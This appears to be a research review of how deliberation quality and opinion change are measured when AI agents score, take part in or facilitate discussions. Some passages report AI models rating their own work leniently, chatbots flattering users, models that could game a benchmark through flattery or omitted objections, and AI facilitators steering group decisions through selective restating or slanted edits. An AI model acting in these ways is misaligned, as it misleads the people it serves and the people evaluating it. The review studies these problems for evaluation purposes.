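The average gap is 0.6, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2. Ana and Ben disagree about everything but are perfectly consistent. The low score comes from Cara, whose reasons are closer to Ben's while her choice is closer to Ana's. If she notices this during the discussion and changes her order to 17, 18, 16, both of her gaps fall to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.87, even though all three people still have different favourites.

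However, the index would also rise to 0.87 if Cara kept her original choice and reversed the order of her considerations to suit it. Most people would call the first change reasoning and the second rationalising. An evaluator can't tell which happened from the single score, but can by reporting the two sets of correlations separately.

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, and it rose in 16 of them. The largest rise, from −0.07 to 0.49, was in a citizens' jury in Queensland on what to do with a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. A Swedish study is more convincing because it had a control group that only filled in the survey twice. The index rose in both groups that deliberated but not in the control group, so repeating the survey doesn't explain the gain.

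The paper argues that mere conformity is also an unlikely explanation, because people answer in private and because drifting towards the same option without sharing the same reasons would lower the index. It accepts that the index could conceivably rise if everyone adopted a framework supplied by experts, but reports no sign of this. That possibility deserves a fresh check when an AI mediator gives every participant the same account of the issue.

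A group of identical people scores a perfect 1, because every correlation is 1 and every gap is 0. The index therefore needs an accompanying measure of diversity, especially if some participants are AI agents.

The formula also matters. Flechtner gives the index a range of −1 to 1, but two correlations can differ by as much as 2, so a very inconsistent group could score below −1. The software manual *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers an original and an adjusted version of the index. It also includes a test that shuffles the data thousands of times to estimate how often chance would produce a score as high as the group's.

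### Getting an AI to do the coding

Software can calculate the Deliberative Reason Index from survey answers in moments. The Discourse Quality Index requires trained people to read every speech, so researchers have started using language models instead.

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) includes the full scoring prompt. For each message, the model gets the policy under discussion, everything the group has said so far, the message itself and the definitions of the codes. It first classifies the message as relevant or irrelevant. For relevant messages, it then returns a code for each category with a one-sentence reason. The categories are the original seven, except that "engagement" (whether the speaker responds to anyone) replaces participation. The model scores every message three times, and the researchers combine the three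 results, add up the categories and average over the group's messages.

Three people coded each of 108 messages to check the model. The model's totals had a decent correlation of 0.70 with the combined human totals, but the results for single categories varied widely. The correlation was 0.74 for level of justification but only 0.05 for respect for groups, where the model and the humans still gave the same code 73% of the time. Most messages get the middle code in that category, so the model can usually match the humans without being able to pick out the exceptions. Raw agreement between Artstein's two annotators was misleading for the same reason.

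Agreement between different runs of the same model was much higher, with a correlation of 0.95 for the group scores, but consistent scores can still be wrong.

*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (Gelauff, Goyal and colleagues, HCOMP 2024) compared a model's ratings with those of eight human annotators. Both rated contributions to video discussions on Stanford's online deliberation platform from 1 to 5 on four measures: justification, novelty, how far they expanded the conversation, and their potential to expand it further. The study treated the average of the other annotators' ratings as correct. By that standard, the model was more accurate than individual annotators, but pairs of annotators were more accurate than the model on justification, and groups of three were more accurate on all four measures.

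By that standard, the model did about as well as two people, which would be good value for a large project. But one person's ratings contain a lot of random error, which averaging reduces, so any consistent rater has an advantage over a single annotator. The comparison also can't detect a bias that the model shares with the annotators, such as favoring fluent speakers.

Gelauff and colleagues then used the model to evaluate the platform's nudges to people who have been silent for a long time. A nudge made someone 65% more likely to ask to speak in the next 30 seconds, and the model rated what they said about as highly as unprompted contributions. This is a sensible use of automated scoring, because random errors in the ratings should largely cancel out over many contributions.

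Liu (2026), in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis, sets a better standard for the checking itself. Liu used an equivalence test to compare four models working together with two trained coders on 200 contributions to House of Commons debates. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the results were:

| Category | Two human coders | AI and lead coder |
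|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The AI passed the test in all three categories, but for counterarguments this means only that it was as unreliable as the humans. Liu suspects that the wording of the coding rules caused the unreliability. This problem matters because evaluators of AI-mediated deliberation particularly want to know whether people took the other side's arguments seriously.

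A model should not grade its own work either. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated debates, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated its own justifications at 2.75 out of 3, while two models from other companies rated them at 1.95.

### Talking to an AI before the discussion

Li and colleagues built their automated scorer for a randomised experiment, published in October 2026, on whether an AI can prepare people to discuss politics. The 1,173 American participants, in 391 groups of three, each considered one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by police, or an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. They first spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

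- chatting with an AI that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason
- answering the same three questions in writing, alone
- watching an irrelevant video

Each group then discussed its policy by text for ten minutes with no AI present. The design is good because the written exercise separates the effect of the AI from the effect of thinking about the questions.

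Groups whose members had talked to the AI scored 0.23 points (0.31 standard deviations) higher on the Discourse Quality Index than groups who had watched the video (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.39 points). About 62% of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The AI groups also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the written-reflection groups, which did not differ detectably from the video groups.

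The gain was 0.38 standard deviations in groups whose members disagreed at the start and 0.04 in groups without opposing views. But only 88 groups had no opposing views, and the confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the AI may not help one kind of group more than the other.

It is also unclear which aspects of the discussion improved. None of the seven categories on its own showed a statistically significant gain over the video, and only level of justification showed one over written reflection. In the groups that disagreed, Li and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to respect for groups, but their model's codes for that category were almost unrelated to human codes.

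A more awkward problem is that the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both talked to participants and scored their discussions. If participants picked up some of its habits of argument, it may have scored them higher for that. Li and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rescore every message, and the two models' group scores had a correlation of 0.88. That is reassuring, but Gemini is also a Google model, and two sets of scores can correlate this well and still give different estimates of a small effect. Human coders who didn't know which groups had talked to the AI could settle the question by scoring a few hundred messages from each arm.

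The participants' own answers give some independent support. Right after the reflection stage, people who had talked to the AI reported understanding their opponents' reasons slightly better than people in either of the other arms did. After everyone had had a real discussion, that difference was no longer statistically significant.

### AI groups that score like people

Developers of simulated citizens' assemblies want to know whether AI agents can deliberate among themselves. DelibSim, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses both instruments to test this. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces it, and Flechtner describes the results more fully.

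Each run used five AI agents and one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents filled in the Deliberative Reason Index survey, discussed the topic for two rounds and filled in the survey again. The 12 topics, 11 combinations of models, three sets of instructions and five repeats made 1,980 runs. A third of these were controls, in which the agents took the survey twice without a discussion. AQuA, an automated version of the Discourse Quality Index, scored the other 1,320 from 0 to 4. Flechtner measured diversity of perspective as the average distance between two agents' survey answers.

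| Measure | Human groups | AI groups told to follow deliberative norms |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse quality (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 (all AI discussions) |
| Rise in Deliberative Reason Index | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in diversity | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The AI groups scored nearly the same as people on discourse quality, although the human score comes from a separate event, a Europe-wide deliberative poll. On the other instrument, an index, the AI groups gained less than a third as much as people did, and the confidence interval for their gain includes zero. The index rose most on a local question about a bridge and fell on more ethical questions, such as begging policy in Uppsala.

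People started far apart and converged, while the AI agents diverged slightly from a starting point of near agreement. Flechtner summarizes AI deliberation as "procedurally excellent, epistemically shallow". In the transcripts, agents politely build on one another's points and rarely defend incompatible positions.

The low diversity is less concerning than it looks, because the set-up produced part of it. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and the randomness in its answers turned off. Groups that start out so similar also have little room to converge, so their slight divergence is weak evidence of a different way of reasoning.

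Flechtner tested this objection in a smaller pilot by giving agents personas drawn from real participants' survey answers. Diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the Deliberative Reason Index still didn't rise. Agreement on considerations grew by 0.066 among the agents and 0.077 among people, which contradicts Flechtner's conclusion that the agents reverse the human pattern by changing the part that people keep stable. The two groups differed on the options, where people's agreement grew by 0.104 and the agents' didn't change. This difference is tentative because it rests on 60 discussions on three topics.

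### Raising the score without improving the discussion

Jang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a discussion can score well even when participants don't respond to each other. They had six AI agents, three on each side of a Korean policy question, debate for three rounds, then reran the debates without letting the agents see what the others wrote. The isolated agents scored at least as high as those in the real debates on justification, appeals to the common good and respect. Groups in which no agent changed sides scored 1.95 out of 2 for respect, compared with 1.25 for groups in which some did. Changing sides isn't a virtue in itself, but agents evidently don't need to be influenced by each other to score high for respect.

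These were AI agents, and people forced to write alone might well produce worse speeches, but the codes measure the same features of a text whoever wrote it. An AI writing assistant might tidy up Tom's reply to Priya like this: "Thank you, Priya. That's a thoughtful proposal, and your point about work is an important one. I'd keep the age at 18, because that's when people can be called for jury service, and rights should come with duties." Tom's reasoning hasn't changed, but his code for demands rises from 0 to 2 and his code for counterarguments from 1 to 3, a total of four points. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, one such rewrite in every 17 relevant messages would produce the whole 0.23-point effect.

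There is no evidence that this happened there, and no AI rewrote anybody's messages. But one of the study's examples shows how much the style of a message matters. Two participants who worried about privacy and consent strongly opposed facial recognition, and neither softened. The one who had talked to the AI granted that the technology has its uses before objecting to it, and averaged 7.40. The other, who had reflected alone, described local police using cameras to stalk their wives and exes, and averaged 3.80. The first participant did engage more with the other side, but the second gave the group a specific claim about how the technology gets abused, and the index gives little credit for illustrations.

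Politeness has some value, since Priya is more likely to listen to the second version of Tom's reply. An evaluator can check for this benefit, for instance by asking her afterwards to state Tom's argument and letting Tom judge whether she got it right. To measure the effect of wording alone, the evaluator can take transcripts of discussions held without AI, have a model make them more courteous without changing the arguments, and score both versions. If the score rises by as much as it did when an AI tool joined the discussion, the tool may have improved only the discussion's politeness.

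Some researchers try to measure the interaction itself. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, record each AI agent's position after every round on a scale from −2 to 2. Their measure of responsiveness counts how often an agent moves closer to the average position the others held in the previous round, giving more weight to moves with good reasons. Their measure of engagement is the average of

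(quality of the reasons, 0 to 1) × (size of the change in position)

so an agent that moves two steps with reasons rated 0.5 contributes 1 for that round. Pitre and colleagues found that their measures matched human judgements of debates better than consensus or a single overall mark from an AI judge did.

However, conformity can also move participants towards the group, and an AI judge still has to rate the reasons. The movement also does not prove that participants listened to each other. In five of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested, the sealed monologues ended with nearly the same split of opinion as the real debates, so much of the movement would have happened without discussion. To isolate the effect of discussion among people, an evaluator needs a similar control group whose members write about the issue for just as long, with the same AI help, but never see what the others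 wrote.

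## Judging changes of view after deliberation

Someone may change their view in a discussion because they heard a good argument, or because everyone else disagreed and they wanted to fit in. Surveys before and after record the same change either way, so an evaluator needs criteria for which changes count in favour of the process.

Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions?*, start from a person's "full-consideration" attitude, meaning the view they would hold with unlimited information and unlimited thought. By definition, this is the view that best fits the person's own values and interests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the appropriateness of a view is

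appropriateness = 1 − |actual view − full-consideration view|

Suppose a voter's support for votes at 16 would be 0.8 after full consideration. If a discussion moves her from 0.3 to 0.6, the appropriateness of her view rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This definition doesn't require people to converge, since two people with different values could both improve by moving further apart.

Luskin and colleagues admit that nobody can observe the attitude a person would hold after full consideration. Evaluators therefore look for patterns across many people that would suggest reasoning or social pressure.

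Opinions in a group can converge because people become more open to each other's reasons or because they become readier to give way. Li and colleagues, who treat a change of belief as neither good nor bad in itself, measured the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group. During the discussion, this distance shrank by 0.37 points in groups that had watched a video, 0.45 in groups that had reflected in writing and 0.56 in groups that had talked to an AI. Either explanation might account for the larger drop in the AI groups, but a clear narrowing in all three conditions doesn't establish that one narrowed more than the others.

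### Four measures of change

Evaluators most often report the change in the group's average view (the mean shift). They also report the change in spread, usually measured by the standard deviation or variance. On party-political questions, they may add the gap between the average views of each party's supporters.

None of these shows whether people changed places. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, propose measuring this as "opinion mixing", using Kendall's rank correlation (τ). The evaluator takes every pair of people and checks whether the one who was more supportive before the discussion is still more supportive afterwards:

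τ = (pairs that keep their order − pairs that swap) / all pairs

τ is 1 if nobody changes places and about 0 if the new order is unrelated to the old one, so a lower τ means more mixing.

Suppose five people rate votes at 16 from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), and consider three ways the discussion might go:

| | Before | Equal move | Squeeze | Reshuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha (Conservative) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
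| Bill (Conservative) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Carmen (no party) | 5 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Dev (Labour) | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ella (Labour) | 9 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Mean | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Gap between parties | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| τ | | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the equal move, everyone goes up by one point. The mean rises, but all ten pairs keep their order, so τ is 1. In the squeeze, everyone moves halfway to the average. The spread and the party gap both halve, and τ is still 1.

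The reshuffle ends with the same five scores as the equal move, so the two have the same mean and spread. But three pairs have swapped order (Asha and Bill, Asha and Dev, Carmen and Dev), so τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

Goyal and colleagues argue that a squeeze looks like conformity, while a reshuffle suggests that people reconsidered. That is a reasonable first guess, but τ would also stay at 1 if an argument impressed all five people equally, and an AI that confused everybody about the question would cause a lot of reshuffling.

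### Deliberative polls

Most of the evidence about such patterns comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issue in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the same survey again, in private.

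Participants in a Deliberative Poll don't have to agree on anything or make a joint decision, and the organisers discourage votes and shows of hands during the process. The task is different when AI mediation aims at a group statement. Luskin and colleagues observe that when a process aims at consensus, the fact that people's views get closer tells us little. This is a reason for caution about the rise in the group agreement index under the Habermas Machine.

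Deliberative polls are attractive as a standard because people who disagree about the voting age might still agree, before knowing which side would gain, that a poll is a fair way to think about the question.

For that to make sense, the discussions must not routinely distort opinion. Luskin and colleagues looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 deliberative polls, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. They counted each group's views on each issue as one case, which gave 2,601 cases. They put all views on a scale from 0 to 1.

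- **Homogenisation** is a fall in the group's spread: H = s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after.
- **Polarisation** is a move of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale: P = (mean₂ − mean₁) × S, where S is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below.
- **Domination** is a move of the average towards the initial view of the more advantaged members: D = (mean₂ − mean₁) × R, where R is 1 if those members started above the group's average and −1 if they started below. "Advantaged" means male, better educated, richer, or all three.

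If social pressure drives opinion change, all three should usually be positive. If people mainly weigh the arguments, each should be positive about half the time.

| | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarisation | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

These averages are tiny. A group of 20 with a middling spread would have an H of 0.015 if two people at opposite extremes each moved a tenth of the scale towards the middle. Yet the average participant moved by 0.203, a fifth of the scale, so the low averages don't mean that people stuck to their opinions.

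This is good evidence that deliberative polls don't routinely polarise people or let richer, better-educated men prevail, but it is weaker evidence about any particular group. Group means moved by 0.092 on average, in one direction or the other, and P averages near zero because the groups that moved towards an extreme roughly balanced those that moved away from it.

The test also can't detect a bias that pushes every group in the same direction. Suppose the briefing materials favoured votes at 16. Groups that started in favour would polarise, groups that started against would moderate, and with similar numbers of each, the average P would be close to zero. Fishkin is also one of the study's authors, so a replication by people with no stake in the method would be welcome.

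### What happens when people only repeat the survey

Two large online deliberative polls, which Stanford ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook, included control groups. The controls answered both surveys but received no briefing and took part in no discussion. The 2022 event concerned bullying and safety in virtual worlds, and the 2023 event concerned AI chatbots. Goyal and colleagues report these results for the typical question (the median):

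| | 2022, deliberated | 2022, survey only | 2023, deliberated | 2023, survey only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 39% | 3% | 9% | 2% |

Deliberation increased mixing on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and on 41 of 44 in 2023. The effect was consistent but small. Merely asking people again gave a τ of 0.296, which means that about 65% of pairs kept their order. Deliberation gave a τ of 0.248, which means that about 62% did, so it swapped only two or three more pairs in every hundred. Many participants probably had no settled opinion about virtual worlds beforehand.

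Extreme views softened to a similar degree among deliberators and controls. The measure is how strongly people's first answers predict a move in the opposite direction, and completely random answers would score 0.71. In 2022, deliberators scored 0.591 and controls 0.582.

In addition to a control group, an evaluator can use a statistical model that separates persuasion from random variation in people's answers. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) uses such a model and defines persuasion as a change in the systematic part of a person's view.

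People in the control groups converged without talking to anyone. In 2023, the variance in their views fell by more than half as much as the deliberators' did. A before-and-after comparison of the deliberators alone would have attributed the whole fall in their variance to deliberation.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls to judge the influence of chatbots. Its premise is that a chatbot's influence is more likely to be benign if talking to it changes people's views in roughly the way a deliberative poll does.

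The 65 policy proposals came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. Some concerned taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy, such as a proposal to pay every adult $1,000 a month. The rest concerned chatbots, such as a proposal that they should be as humanlike as possible.

The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals in their topic from 0 to 10, chatted with the model and rated them again. Three-quarters of them discussed the topic and were told to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. These chats lasted ten minutes on average. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone, only to keep their names and makers secret.

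The remaining quarter talked to the same models about travel. This is a clever control because half of the topics were about chatbots, and simply using a chatbot might change what people think of chatbots.

About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original poll. The two were positively related, both for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for the questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). The relationship held within groups defined by party or by initial opinion. The researchers found no such relationship among the people who talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26), but that condition had a third as many people, so a relationship would have been harder to detect.

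Ten minutes with a chatbot tended to move people in the same direction as a much longer event with briefings, experts and fellow citizens. This is somewhat reassuring, but a correlation can be high even when the shifts themselves differ. For example, if deliberation moves support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and an AI moves it by +2, +1 and 0, the correlation is 1, even though the AI's shift is one point higher on every proposal. Evaluators should therefore also report the average difference between the two sets of shifts.

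Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the six models' effects, although participants liked some models much more than others. However, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed a model with a moderate slant on one topic.

### Where the polls and the chatbots differed

The resemblance does not extend to disagreement. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation of people's views rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the questions about chatbots, whereas it fell by 0.13 in the original polls. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but hardly changed in the AI conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

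It is safer to conclude that the conversations failed to bring people together than that they drove people apart. Participants' answers were clearly more spread out than their earlier ones (p < 0.01), but the rise in spread did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The researchers also had not preregistered the party-gap analysis.

The contrast with the polls may also be exaggerated, because some of the narrowing in the polls may have come from repeating the survey. The fall of 0.13 is a before-and-after figure, and in one of the four polls, the 2023 Meta event, the control group converged too.

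I would still expect a real difference, because the polls put people in a room with their opponents and the chatbots did not.

 

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one explanation, because a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear won't challenge them as an opponent would. They did not test this explanation.

In a separate experiment, reported in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), some people argued their own side of a political issue while an AI presented the opposing views, and others argued against their own side. The first group became less polarised than the second, both in their stances on the issue and in their feelings about those who disagreed. The differences were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. Still, a chatbot that argues back may bring people closer together than one that only helps them explore their views.

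### Do the shifts in the polls come from good influences?

DeliberationBench assumes that opinion changes in deliberative polls stem mainly from good influences, such as new information, reflection and discussion. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who created the benchmark, state this assumption openly. If the shifts come from slanted briefings or a wish to please the moderator, a chatbot that produces the same shifts deserves no credit.

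There is decent evidence that the discussions themselves change minds. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, ran an experiment inside a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut. Half the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns first and expanding the local airport second, and the other half did the reverse. Comparing the halves partway through separates the effect of discussing an issue from the effects of the invitation, the briefing materials and casual chat. According to J-PAL's summary of the study, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, the discussions caused most of the change on revenue sharing. They had a smaller effect on the airport, probably because people had already heard a lot about it.

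That leaves open whether people responded to reasons or to each other. Goyal and colleagues used AI models to code 6,232 statements from a 2021 event with 38 American colleges and universities. The more support people expressed for a proposal in a room, the more the room's average view moved towards it. A room whose statements averaged halfway between neutral and supportive moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on the 0-to-10 scale than a neutral room. The pattern held, somewhat more weakly, among people who never spoke on that proposal.

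Conformity would produce the same pattern. The better evidence for reasoning is that the link was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their positions more fully (p = 0.021). But the models scored justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a touching story could score as well as a sound argument. The novelty of the arguments made no detectable difference, which counts slightly against the idea that people change their minds because they learn something new. The event had no control group, and people may have formed their new views from the briefing before they spoke.

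The direction of the shifts can also be a problem. In *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, Sanders (2012) studied a three-day poll held before the 2009 European elections. Compared with a control group, participants became more liberal on immigration and greener on climate change. Sanders examined five possible reasons for these shifts, but the cause is hard to establish. Someone who wants less immigration could reasonably ask who wrote the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts have to choose what goes into these materials and that no such choice is perfectly neutral.

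An evaluator can also check whether a change lasts, since a change made to please other participants should fade after people go home. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* reports that people who had deliberated for a weekend differed from a control group in how they voted about a year later. The article attributes this to greater political engagement, so the result doesn't show that their views on each issue lasted. A lasting change also isn't necessarily a good one, because people can hold a false belief for years. The check is still useful, and DeliberationBench lacks it because its participants answered the second survey right after the chat.

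The assumption is plausible but unproven. There is fairly strong evidence that discussion changes minds and suggestive evidence that good reasons cause much of that change, but nobody has ruled out a slant in the materials.

### Why a high score should not be the goal

Hewitt and colleagues warn developers not to train models to score well on DeliberationBench. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for moving users' support for a wealth tax by the same amount as the poll did. The chatbot could earn the reward through flattery, or by leaving out the strongest objection, because the benchmark records only users' resulting views. Training could also penalise a chatbot for doing better than the poll, for instance by telling users something important that was not in the briefing materials.

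In their article about the benchmark, Kroner Dale and colleagues say that a correlation of one is not necessarily the best result, but that a correlation of zero is a cause for concern and a negative correlation is worse. They acknowledge that they have to assume a different random sample of the public would have changed its mind in a broadly similar way. They recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly. This modest use seems right. It treats a low score as a reason to investigate, without taking a high score as proof that a model is sound.

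The polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Keeping the benchmark useful would require regular new polls and new experiments with each model.

To save money, Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to use simulated users for routine checks and to run human experiments only when the simulation finds something unusual. They intend to validate the simulation against human data first, and they will need to. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, gave five AI models the profiles of 526 people from America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll. The models answered survey questions as those people, with and without the briefing materials. On five questions about the opposing party, the changes on a 0-to-10 scale were:

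| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

Depending on the model, the simulated people became more hostile, became far less hostile or hardly changed. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, the simulated people became 0.75 points less hostile with both models tested, even though such articles seem unlikely to teach anyone about the other party.

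The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the human participants had also discussed the issues with each other. GPT-5.1 also did better on policy questions, the kind DeliberationBench uses, where it moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of 47. But a simulation that gets the direction wrong on about a quarter of the questions could easily miss a biased chatbot or flag a harmless one.

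### Adding the missing side to a group discussion

Xia and colleagues ran a small Dutch experiment on climate policy to test whether an AI can stop a group from moving further in the direction it already leans. Each of the four student groups held two 15-minute online discussions, one about compulsory energy improvements to homes and one about more wind farms in the North Sea. A different AI joined each discussion and posted a message after every two and a half minutes of chat.

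One AI looked for common ground and suggested a compromise. The other raised views missing from the group, using profiles built from a national survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people. It introduced the kind of person who was missing and argued from that person's position with evidence from a prepared collection of documents.

With the AI that sought common ground, two of the four groups ended with a more extreme average view on the side they had started on. This was clearest in a group where three of the four members had opposed the policy from the beginning. With the AI that raised missing views, most groups became more moderate. Fewer individuals moved toward their group's initial leaning, but the number who moved against it did not rise, so the main effect was that more people kept their initial view. Participants credited this AI mainly with adding arguments, and less with making it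 easier to express an unpopular opinion.

The sample is tiny, and the groups started from different average positions under the two AIs. This difference also weakens the comparison, because a group that starts near one end of the scale has more room to move back toward the other. Xia and colleagues present their findings as descriptive and not conclusive.

A larger study could establish whether the effect is real, but not whether it is an improvement. An AI that keeps supplying arguments the group hasn't considered will tend to move the group away from its initial view, whatever that view is. If three of the four students opposed the policy for reasons that would have survived full consideration, moving them towards the middle made their views less appropriate, even though the group became less polarised.

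## Detecting steering by an AI mediator or facilitator

In the Dutch experiment, the AI raised missing views openly, but an AI mediator or facilitator can also influence a group without stating any view. Steering occurs when the AI, rather than the participants' own exchange of reasons, changes what they decide. It is hard to see in a transcript because every message from the AI may be accurate and polite.

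### How an AI can steer without stating a view

The simplest way for a facilitator to steer a discussion is to choose what to repeat. Suppose a facilitator's recap of a discussion about the voting age mentions jury service twice and leaves out tax. Nobody has argued against the tax point, but the group is less likely to return to it. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) warns that this can happen even if the AI only advises a human moderator in private, because the follow-up questions it suggests and the remarks it paraphrases can draw attention to some stories and away from others.

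Where information appears can also affect how much it sways people. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that people who saw slanted AI summaries of debated topics moved towards the summary's side. Their attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle, but its position made no such difference to which policies they supported. A facilitator similarly influences which proposal a group discusses first.

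An AI can shift the opinion a text expresses even when instructed to preserve it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their voice and meaning. They scored each post's stance before and after the edit, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Gemma 3 made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism, and the other model families behaved similarly.

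The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so this looks more like a general tendency toward positive wording than a partisan lean. The tendency could still affect a close decision. An AI mediator that makes every "yes" answer sound more positive would help supporters of votes at 16 if the question is "Should we lower the voting age?" and hurt them if it is "Should we keep the voting age at 18?"

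A small tilt can also grow as people keep reading each other through the same AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by assuming that at each step

new opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion read from others

where λ is how stubborn the person is. The AI turns each opinion x into m × x + (1 − m) × ν before anyone else reads it. Here ν is the opinion that the AI treats as neutral, and an m close to 1 means light editing. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, λ is 0.2, and the AI pulls each message a tenth of the way towards 0.7. One edit moves an opinion from 0.5 to 0.52. After many exchanges the group settles at about 0.56, nearly three times as far from where it began. A short discussion would cover only part of that distance, but measuring the tilt in single messages can still understate the effect on a long one.

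### The charity allocation experiments

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind found signs of steering in live discussions. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* reports two experiments in which groups of three divided a real budget of $7,200 among nine charities. The experiments had 879 participants, counting 33 repeat visits. Each group completed three rounds, with three different charities in each. In every round, people privately split the budget, discussed it by text for five minutes and then privately split it again. Participants knew that groups that agreed more closely had more say over the real money.

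One experiment compared three AI models as facilitators in 68 groups. The other, with 225 groups, compared rounds without a facilitator to rounds with two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version summarised the discussion, and the other watched for problems such as a silent member or hasty agreement and usually responded with a question. The researchers instructed both versions to be neutral and not to introduce ideas of their own.

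Neither version of the facilitator significantly increased consensus compared with having no facilitator. On a scale from 0 to 100, based on Krippendorff's alpha, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. There was little room for improvement, since at least half of the unfacilitated rounds ended in perfect agreement.

Some of the money went to different charities, though. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotter than without a facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser (p < 0.001). Three charities shared each round's budget, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. The two facilitators together cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 this experiment paid out, by a rough calculation that ignores the extra weight for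 consensus.

The consensus score can't detect such a shift, because it measures only how close people are to each other. Here is an invented example:

| | Women | Oceans | Orphans | Group's consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, before | 60% | 20% | 20% | 14 |
| Omar, before | 40% | 30% | 30% | 14 |
| Pete, before | 20% | 40% | 40% | 14 |
| All three, after talking without AI | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100 |
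| All three, after an AI keeps repeating Pete's split | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100 |

Agreement is perfect in both endings, but the women's charity gets half as much in the second.

Parisi and colleagues suggest that real facilitators did something similar. When a facilitator restates one person's unusual proposal, the numbers may anchor everyone, as a suggested score can anchor a rater. In one discussion with Gemini as facilitator, a participant mentioned giving two animal charities 50% each and an orphans' charity nothing, but offered to change. Another had given the orphans' charity 20%. The facilitator's next five messages, all within a minute and a half, mentioned the 50/50/0 split, and everyone accepted it. But the facilitator also asked whether anyone wanted to keep something for the orphans, and all three participants had preferred the animal charities from the start.

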